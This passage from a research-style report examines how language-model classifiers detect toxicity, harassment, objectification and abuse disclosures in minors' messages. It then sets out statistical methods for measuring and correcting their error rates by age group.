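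These scores do not describe performance on ordinary messages, because every toxic message in the collection is one that adults had judged non-toxic. The collection therefore leaves out the open insults and threats that are probably easiest to detect. It also leaves out messages that adults find toxic but young people take as a joke, so it can't be used to measure how often a model wrongly flags friendly banter. Far fewer than 57% of the messages that a teenager receives are likely to be toxic. On ordinary messages, GPT-4o's overall accuracy would probably be higher, but a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

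### Comments that objectify children

Some comments about children are a problem even though they sound like compliments. Schirmer, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Child Objectification on Social Media*, define objectification as language that reduces a child to physical attributes instead of treating the child as a person. They distinguish four kinds:

- sexualised or age-inappropriate comments, such as "She's gonna be a heartbreaker"
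- comparisons of children's looks with those of other children or adults
- exaggerated talk of cuteness, such as calling a child a tiny doll
- possessive comments, such as "She's mine!"

None of these examples is rude, so a detector that applied Jigsaw's definition correctly would pass them all.

The researchers collected 562,508 English comments on 9,090 TikTok videos that showed children under 13. Adults, usually the parents, ran the accounts. Three researchers labelled 6,000 comments, and their agreement on objectification was 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters). They then discussed the ambiguous cases. The language models received the four categories in the prompt, with or without examples, while RoBERTa and a simpler classifier based on short word sequences learned from the labelled comments.

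| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Word-sequence classifier | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Llama, with examples | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama, no examples | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, with examples | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

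Even the simple classifier beat every language model, probably because it was trained on labels from the same people. Adding examples to the prompt did not make up for the language models' lack of this training, and it made GPT-4 worse. The models are old, and the paper refers to Llama as Llama 2 in one place and Llama 3 in another.

The models did better at recognising any comment about a child's appearance, objectifying or not. GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.51 on this task when given examples, compared with 0.74 for RoBERTa.

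Two recurring errors show that a comment's meaning can depend on who is speaking and about whom. All the language models misclassified "My little one", which is harmless when a parent means their own child but possessive when a stranger means the child in the video. They also flagged "Mommy looks so sexy in that dress", which sexualises the mother, not the child. A definition that names the child as the target might help with the second comment, but classifying the first may require knowing who wrote it.

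Schirmer and colleagues used RoBERTa to label the whole collection and found that 2.9% of comments were objectifying. RoBERTa misses objectifying comments more often than it wrongly flags other comments. If its measured precision and recall held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 4%.

### Harassment in adolescents' direct messages

*Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* uses messages closer to what minors receive in private. Twenty-six adolescents donated 80,053 Instagram messages. Pairs of young adults labelled 14,604 of them as harassment or not, after seeing the ten messages before each one, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then left out the messages that the adolescents had sent. Of the 7,525 messages in the final test, 40 were harassment, or about one in 190.

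The detector showed Llama 4 Scout the 50 preceding messages. The model first gave a verdict and a reason. If the verdict was "harassment", the model checked it again with a more cautious prompt, which cut false alarms from 156 to 109. The researchers compared the detector with toxic-bert and a majority vote of 30 classifiers trained on public posts.

| Detector | Harassing messages caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 7,485) | Precision | F1 |
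|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, two steps | 24 | 109 | 18% | 0.28 |
| Vote of 30 classifiers | 16 | 82 | 16% | 0.23 |
| toxic-bert | 13 | 135 | 9% | 0.14 |

Llama's false-positive rate is only 1.5%, but harassment is so rare that more than four in five of the messages it flags are not harassment. Its accuracy of 98.3% is lower than the 99.5% a detector would reach by never flagging anything. The F1 score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers revised the prompts dozens of times using results on the same labelled messages.

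The labels are also not very reliable. The two annotators agreed on 97.2% of messages, but their kappa was only 0.11. Those figures imply that they both chose "harassment" for fewer than about 30 of the 14,604 messages and disagreed about some 400. The third person therefore decided the label in most cases of possible harassment.

The adolescents who received the messages did not label them. The model's instructions may also have left out some of what hurts young people, since they excluded passive-aggressive messages from harassment and ruled out guessing at unknown terms. Under these rules, the model would probably not flag the remark about hard work or an insult in new slang. But it also missed some open hostility that the rules did not exclude, including a message that called a group of people idiotic with an expletive.

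### How much the conversation helps

The researchers conclude that conversational context is critical, partly because their annotators often couldn't judge a message without it. Llama's lead over the other detectors is weaker evidence for this, because Llama 4 Scout is far larger and newer than toxic-bert and might have led even on single messages. Nobody ran Llama on the same messages with and without the conversation. When the researchers gave toxic-bert whole conversations, its results got worse, probably because it was trained on short texts.

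Two other papers also support considering context. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey, notes that a single comment often doesn't capture bullying, which can build up over an exchange. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) makes the same point about detectors that treat each message independently, and adds that the datasets that include conversations represent young people poorly.

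In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined what can get past the chat filter on Roblox, a children's gaming platform. They recorded about two million chat messages from public servers of four games, in versions for ages 9+ and 13+. Roblox's automatic moderation had already masked parts of 88,273 messages. The researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 messages and used gpt-oss-120b, the best of four language models they had tried, to look for unsafe content. The model marked 7,254 of 38,856 blocks (19%) as possibly unsafe.

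Kaushik and colleagues then read a selection of the marked messages. They found grooming, sexual content, bullying and requests for personal information, and concluded that Roblox filters out isolated explicit words but misses harm that develops over a conversation. In an invented example, a player asks a child's age, then whether anyone else is home, then for a username on another app. A filter that checks each question separately would probably allow all of them. The study doesn't show how common such conversations are, because some marked blocks were safe and the model may have missed unsafe ones.

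Context can also cause errors, as it did for Claude Haiku 5.5 on the news comments. A platform should therefore test the same model with and without earlier messages before assuming that more context helps.

### Conversations with chatbots

Minors also receive messages from chatbots, and general safety filters miss many of the risks in them. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and chatbots. About a quarter came from real conversations that people aged 13 to 21 had shared, and language models wrote the rest. Researchers had labelled 63% of the exchanges risky, for reasons including manipulation, bad advice and emotional dependence as well as abusive language.

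| Filter | Recall, own categories | Recall, youth categories in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 5% | not possible |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8% | 8% |
| Perspective API | 23% | not possible |
| WildGuard | 35% | 44% |
| Aegis | 45% | 66% |

Much of this comes from a mismatch of definitions, since Perspective was not designed to detect bad advice. But the filters also missed 30% to 75% of the exchanges with toxic or abusive language, which most of the filters are supposed to catch.

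Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Aegis on similar exchanges to make a new filter, YouthSafe, which raised recall to 89% with a precision of 88%. These figures imply that YouthSafe also flags about 21% of safe exchanges. Only 23% of the real exchanges they collected were risky, so about 56% of its flags would be correct at that rate if its error rates stayed the same. The test gave the filters each exchange without the earlier conversation, so it could not measure risks that build up slowly.

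A child may also tell a chatbot about harm that somebody else is causing. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, give the example of a girl who asks for homework help and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. They examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks and could classify the definitions of 144. Of these, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 what a user intends, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who reports abuse by another person. Child abuse appears only as something a model must not describe or encourage.

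Egal and Taskin's own small test suggests that chatbots handle such messages inconsistently. They sent five invented disclosures to six chatbots in August 2026. All six recognised the harm when a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. When a child reported violence and then took it back, three accepted the retraction. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

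Adding the missing category to a filter would not be enough. A filter that blocks flagged messages would silence the child, and an automatic alert to a parent could reach the abuser. Egal and Taskin also warn that a very sensitive detector would flag thousands of ordinary complaints, such as "my dad yelled at me".

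## Checking a classifier before using it on young people's messages

There seem to be no published false-positive rates by age for general language models, so a platform that wants to use one on young people's messages has to measure those rates itself. A basic comparison takes about 1,500 labelled messages. The hard part is choosing the messages and finding the right people to label them.

### Starting with the decision

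The platform should first write down what will happen to a flagged message, because that determines how many errors it can tolerate. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of a moderator's time if a flag only moves the message up a review queue, but if the platform deletes flagged messages, a harmless joke disappears and its author may never learn why.

Suppose missing a toxic message is λ times as bad as raising a false alarm. If a message has probability *q* of being toxic, acting on it is worthwhile when *q*λ is greater than 1 − *q*, which is the same as *q* being greater than 1 ÷ (1 + λ). The values of λ below are invented.

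| Action | λ | Chance of toxicity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Move the message up a moderator's queue | 19 | 5% |
| Hide it until the reader clicks | 3 | 25% |
| Delete it | 1/4 | 80% |
| Suspend the sender | 1/19 | 95% |

People will disagree about λ, but if they settle it before the test, nobody can later pick the value that makes the detector look good. The model's score can be used as *q* only if someone has checked that it matches how often messages are toxic. For instance, about 80% of the messages it scores at 80 should be toxic.

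The decision also determines whose messages to collect. A platform that wants to delete messages written by minors needs to measure the classifier's false-positive rate on those messages. If it wants to protect minors from abuse, it needs to measure recall on the messages they receive, many of which adults may have written.

### Sampling messages by age

The test messages should be a random sample from each age group, taken from the same weeks and the same parts of the platform, rather than the results of a keyword search. Ages should come from registration data, even though it is imperfect, because language models guess ages badly. Limiting the number of messages per person also helps, since one user wrote 38% of the Discord collection.

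Random samples contain few toxic messages. Pinterest handles this by sampling content with high risk scores more often, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. It then weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts one tenth as much, so the estimates still describe the whole platform.

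Because of privacy, every source of messages involves a compromise. A platform's own logs cover all its users, but those users never agreed to let strangers read their chats. Donors consent to sharing their messages, but they may be unusual, and the other person in the chat has usually not agreed. Public channels raise fewer objections but may be a poor guide to private messages.

Li and colleagues got approval from an ethics board and required a parent's or guardian's consent for participants under 18. They also explained how to delete annotations and offered access to social workers. Parental consent protects children, but it may also keep some of the worst messages out of the sample, because a teenager is unlikely to ask a parent for permission to donate messages in which that parent insults them.

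The platform should remove names and contact details before anyone labels the messages, and delete the sample once it no longer needs it. It should also show labelers the preceding messages, because without that context they can't tell whether "let him cook" is praise or mockery.

### Getting labels from young people and adults

Young people and adults should label the same messages separately, with the same context. Young people are more likely to know the slang and which messages hurt, while adults may be better at recognising grooming. Having three labellers in each group gives each group a majority verdict on every message.

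The false-positive rate is clearest when it includes only messages that both adults and young people call harmless. Messages they disagree on need a separate count. If a model flags 60% of the messages that only adults find toxic but 20% of those that only young people find toxic, its flags match the adults' labels more closely, and the platform has to decide whether it wants that.

The difference may be small. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) checked whether a model disagreed more with annotators from some demographic groups than with those from others. In the collection with the largest gap, the model disagreed with 38% of Black annotators' labels and with 23% to 30% of labels from other ethnic groups. None of the 21 tests across three collections remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

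The wording of the question matters for human labellers too. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. In a pilot with a single overall question, the workers' agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. They were then asked two separate questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. With these questions, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was 0.43 to 0.49. Someone testing a classifier on young people's messages could similarly ask labellers whom a message is about and then whether it would hurt that person.

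The crowd workers cost about five cents per judgement. At that price, six judgements on each of 1,500 messages would cost less than $500, though recruiting minors properly would cost more.

### Freezing the detector and choosing the sample size

The platform should choose the model version, prompt and cut-off using messages that aren't in the test set, and fix them before anyone looks at the test results. Otherwise, the measured error rates could be too low.

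The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose the false-positive rate is *F*₁ = 10% for adults and *F*₂ = 15% for minors, with an average of *F̄* = 12.5%. The number of non-toxic messages needed from each group is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*F̄*(1 − *F̄*)) + 0.84 √(*F*₁(1 − *F*₁) + *F*₂(1 − *F*₂))]² ÷ (*F*₂ − *F*₁)² ≈ 690

The 1.96 belongs to a test at the 5% level, which reports a difference in one of 20 repeats when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect this particular difference in four of five repeats. Other comparisons need more labels, especially if they concern recall:

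| Difference to detect | Needed per group | Messages to label per group if 8% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rates of 10% and 15% | 690 non-toxic | 750 |
| False-positive rates of 10% and 12% | 3,840 non-toxic | 4,170 |
| Recall of 80% and 70% | 295 toxic | 3,690 |

The formula treats every message as independent, but one person's messages resemble each other. If each writer contributes ten messages, and the correlation between wrong flags on two messages by the same writer is 0.05, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, or about 1,000 messages instead of 690.

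A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the rates are equal. With 690 independent messages per group and an observed rate of 10% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +3 percentage points. The platform should publish that interval with the two rates.

If minors do face more false alarms, the platform can raise the cut-off for their messages, but it then has to check recall again.

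### Repeating the test

Testers can run a new model version on the old test messages and review only the verdicts that changed, which takes little enough work to do before every update. Testing on new slang requires new messages and labels, because the old sample doesn't contain recent insults.

Pinterest monitors its labelling model continuously, partly by checking random subsamples against human judgement. When the measured share of violations jumps, Dobi and colleagues have the model label the same items again and send experts the flags that most influence the estimate before accepting that the change is real. A platform could do the same when flags on minors' messages suddenly rise, since the cause might be a new joke.

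### Why the usual correction can fail

A researcher may want to know whether minors write more toxic messages than adults, rather than which messages to remove. The flag rate alone can't answer this, because it mixes correct flags with false alarms. If *p* is the true toxic share, *R* recall and *F* the false-positive rate, the flag rate is *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Solving for *p* gives the usual correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

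true share = (flag rate − *F*) ÷ (*R* − *F*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *R* and *F* from a human-labelled sample and applying this correction when language models grade other models' answers. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest normally report the uncorrected figure. They apply the correction if the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or if the model's bias relative to human labels grows large enough to look like a real trend.

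The correction works if *R* and *F* are accurate for the group in question. In the following invented example, adults and minors write the same number of toxic messages, but the detector flags twice as many harmless messages from minors as from adults.

| | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| True toxic share | 8% | 8% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Flag rate | 15.6% | 24.8% |
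| Corrected with a pooled false-positive rate of 15% | 0.9% | 15.1% |
| Corrected with each group's own rate | 8% | 8% |

The pooled correction widens the apparent gap between minors and adults from 9.2 to 14.2 percentage points, even though there is no real difference in toxicity. It subtracts the same 15 points from both flag rates, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by 0.65, which enlarges it. A researcher would conclude that minors' messages are toxic about 16 times as often as adults' messages.

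Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader's *R* − *F* was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. On these questions, a correction that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring *R* − *F* separately for each group before sharing any error rates. Sharing may be unsafe even if the two values don't differ significantly.

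Yue and Vance simulated the correction on conversation statistics, such as the trend with reply depth, for 471 combinations of detector, collection and statistic. Each simulation used 2,000 randomly chosen human labels. In 89% of the combinations, the corrected 95% interval contained the true value less than 90% of the time. In the median combination, it never contained the true value.

### Correcting statistics with a human-labelled sample

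Other methods don't assume that error rates are equal across groups, but they need human labels on a sample of messages drawn with known probabilities. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that their validity depends on how the researcher draws this sample, not on assumptions about the model's mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the human labels and uses the model to make the estimate more precise. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates the toxic share as

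human toxic share in the sample + *w* × (flag rate for all messages − flag rate in the sample)

The weight *w* depends on how well the model's flags predict the human labels. Suppose people label 1,000 of 100,000 messages by minors and call 7.4% of them toxic. The model flags 23.8% of the sample but 24.8% of all the messages, which suggests that the sample is slightly less toxic than the rest. With a weight of 0.24, the estimate rises by 0.24 × 1.0 percentage points, from 7.4% to about 7.6%.

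For the minors in the invented example, the best possible weight is about 0.24, which is low because the model classifies their messages poorly. With the model, 1,000 human labels are as informative as about 1,170 without it. For adults, whose messages the model classifies better, the equivalent is about 1,380. With 1,000 labels in each group, using the model shrinks the 95% margin for the difference in toxic share from ±2.4 to ±2.1 percentage points. Most of the precision still comes from the human labels, which would be enough to rule out the false gap of 14.2 points even without the model.

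Design-based supervised learning (DSL) corrects the prediction for each message. Suppose a model gives a toxic message a 0.3 probability of being toxic, and the message has a one-in-ten chance of being sent to a human for labeling. If a human labels it toxic, DSL assigns it the value 0.3 + (1 − 0.3) ÷ 0.1 = 7.3. If it isn't sent to a human, it keeps the value 0.3. Over repeated samples, the average is 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1, the correct label. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), this works however biased the model is, if the sampling probabilities are known and none is close to zero.

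A value of 7.3 makes sense as part of an average but isn't useful for judging the message itself. These methods correct statistics, so they don't help a teenager whose joke was wrongly flagged.

Replacing the model's labels with human ones where they exist, and keeping the rest, would barely help in the invented example. With 1,000 human labels among 100,000 messages, the minors' apparent toxic share would fall only from 24.8% to about 24.6%.

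Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, also chooses which messages people should label. It starts with a small pilot sample and trains a simple model to predict the human labels from several detectors' scores and the message's place in the conversation. It then collects more labels in four waves and retrains the model after each. A message is more likely to be selected if it strongly affects the statistic or its label is hard to predict. Among messages that affect the statistic equally, the chance of selection is roughly proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of toxicity. A message with a *p* of 50% is therefore about 3.6 times as likely to go to a human as one with a *p* of 2%. Every message has some chance of being selected, in case the predictions are wrong.

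Yue and Vance tested the methods on collections that people had already labelled in full, so they knew the true values. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contain the true value, and the worst case is the lowest coverage for any combination of detector, collection and statistic.

| Method | Average coverage, 250 labels | Worst case, 250 labels | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's, 1,000 to 8,000 labels |
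|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | – |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 0.75 |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 0.63 |

Threadsafe's margin for the trend in toxicity with reply depth was ±1.34 percentage points per level with 250 labels, ±0.54 with 1,000 and ±0.16 with 8,000. The true trend was −0.12, so 1,000 labels were typically enough to rule out the rise of 0.93 that Claude Haiku 5.5 had produced, but even 8,000 were too few to show that toxicity falls with depth. Measuring whether toxic comments attract toxic replies took more labels, because people have to label both the comment and the reply. On the news comments, finding a detector's error in that statistic usually took at least 8,000 labels, and sometimes 16,000 were not enough.

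Each of these labels was a majority vote, usually of four people, so 1,000 labels required about 4,000 judgements. The intervals were 1.53 times as wide with one rater per label and 1.16 times as wide with three. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends DSL to human labels that contain errors.

Nobody seems to have tried Threadsafe on age groups. Its guarantee should apply to the difference between minors' and adults' shares of toxic messages, because that difference, like the depth trend, is a weighted sum of the labels. But for a comparison this simple, a random sample from each group may be enough.

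### Improving individual verdicts

Rewriting the definition is the easiest remedy, and it can help if the model and the labellers apply the rule differently, for example on whether friendly insults between teammates count. It won't help with words that are unfamiliar to the model. Splitting the question in two may work better than adding more text. GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of the TikTok comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile to immigrants when given a single question, but 34% when given two, which was within one percentage point of the human labellers' share.

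Adding the earlier messages is the only remedy that could help a classifier tell praise from mockery when the words are identical. But it exposes more of a private chat to the system, and it can add errors, as it did for Haiku.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on young people's labels and improved three of them, but fine-tuning requires many such labels, and more whenever the slang changes.

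Labels from a language model are far cheaper than human labels for this training. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on human or model labels and tested them all against human majority votes. The table gives the range of macro-F1 across the four classifiers.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
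| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 25,000 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |
| Qwen3.5 | about 25,000 | own hardware | 0.724–0.748 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of human labels. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than the human labels for three of the four classifiers, at about a tenth of the cost.

Hakimi and colleagues still needed human labels to find that GPT-5.2 labelled comments on border control as hostile more often than people did, by 49 percentage points. If a model misreads new slang in young people's messages, it could repeat the mistake across thousands of training labels. A small budget for young labellers is therefore best spent on the test set first, then on the kinds of message where the test shows errors.

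Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Their confidence was above 90% on 11% to 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence predictions to a moderator would miss many of these errors.

### What human review can and cannot fix

Human moderators are vital for understanding context, but *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European civil-society organisation ECNL, notes that their work is costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, suggests that language models could leave moderators more time for complex cases.

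The benefit depends on how accurate the moderators are. In the invented example, the model flags 2,480 of 10,000 messages by minors, of which 640 are toxic and 1,840 are harmless. Suppose a moderator then checks every flagged message and is as accurate as the single rater of news comments, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 6.5%.

| | Model alone | Model, then moderator |
|---|---|---|
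| Toxic messages removed (of 800) | 640 | 384 |
| Harmless messages removed (of 9,200) | 1,840 | 120 |
| Precision | 26% | 76% |
| Recall | 80% | 48% |

Review by a moderator prevents most wrongful deletions but also lets through many toxic messages that the model caught. The precision of 76% is still below the 80% that deletion required with the invented costs. The calculation also assumes that the moderator's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Both may misread the same slang, so the result could be worse on real messages. Moderators would need a current slang glossary or young advisers.

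Platforms have no agreed standard yet for combining the two. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research meant to lead to industry-wide guidance. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has had early, confidential access to Meta's new moderation system. It sees possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users, but warns of bias and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. In October 2026 it asked for public comments on when to pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how to test and audit such systems.

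The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* calls for continuous monitoring, independent evaluation, openness about error rates and a real way for users to challenge decisions. To be useful for minors, the published error rates would have to be broken down by age. Appeals can't replace that measurement, because a 13-year-old whose joke is removed may not know how to appeal. A low number of appeals from minors is therefore weak evidence that the detector is fair to them.
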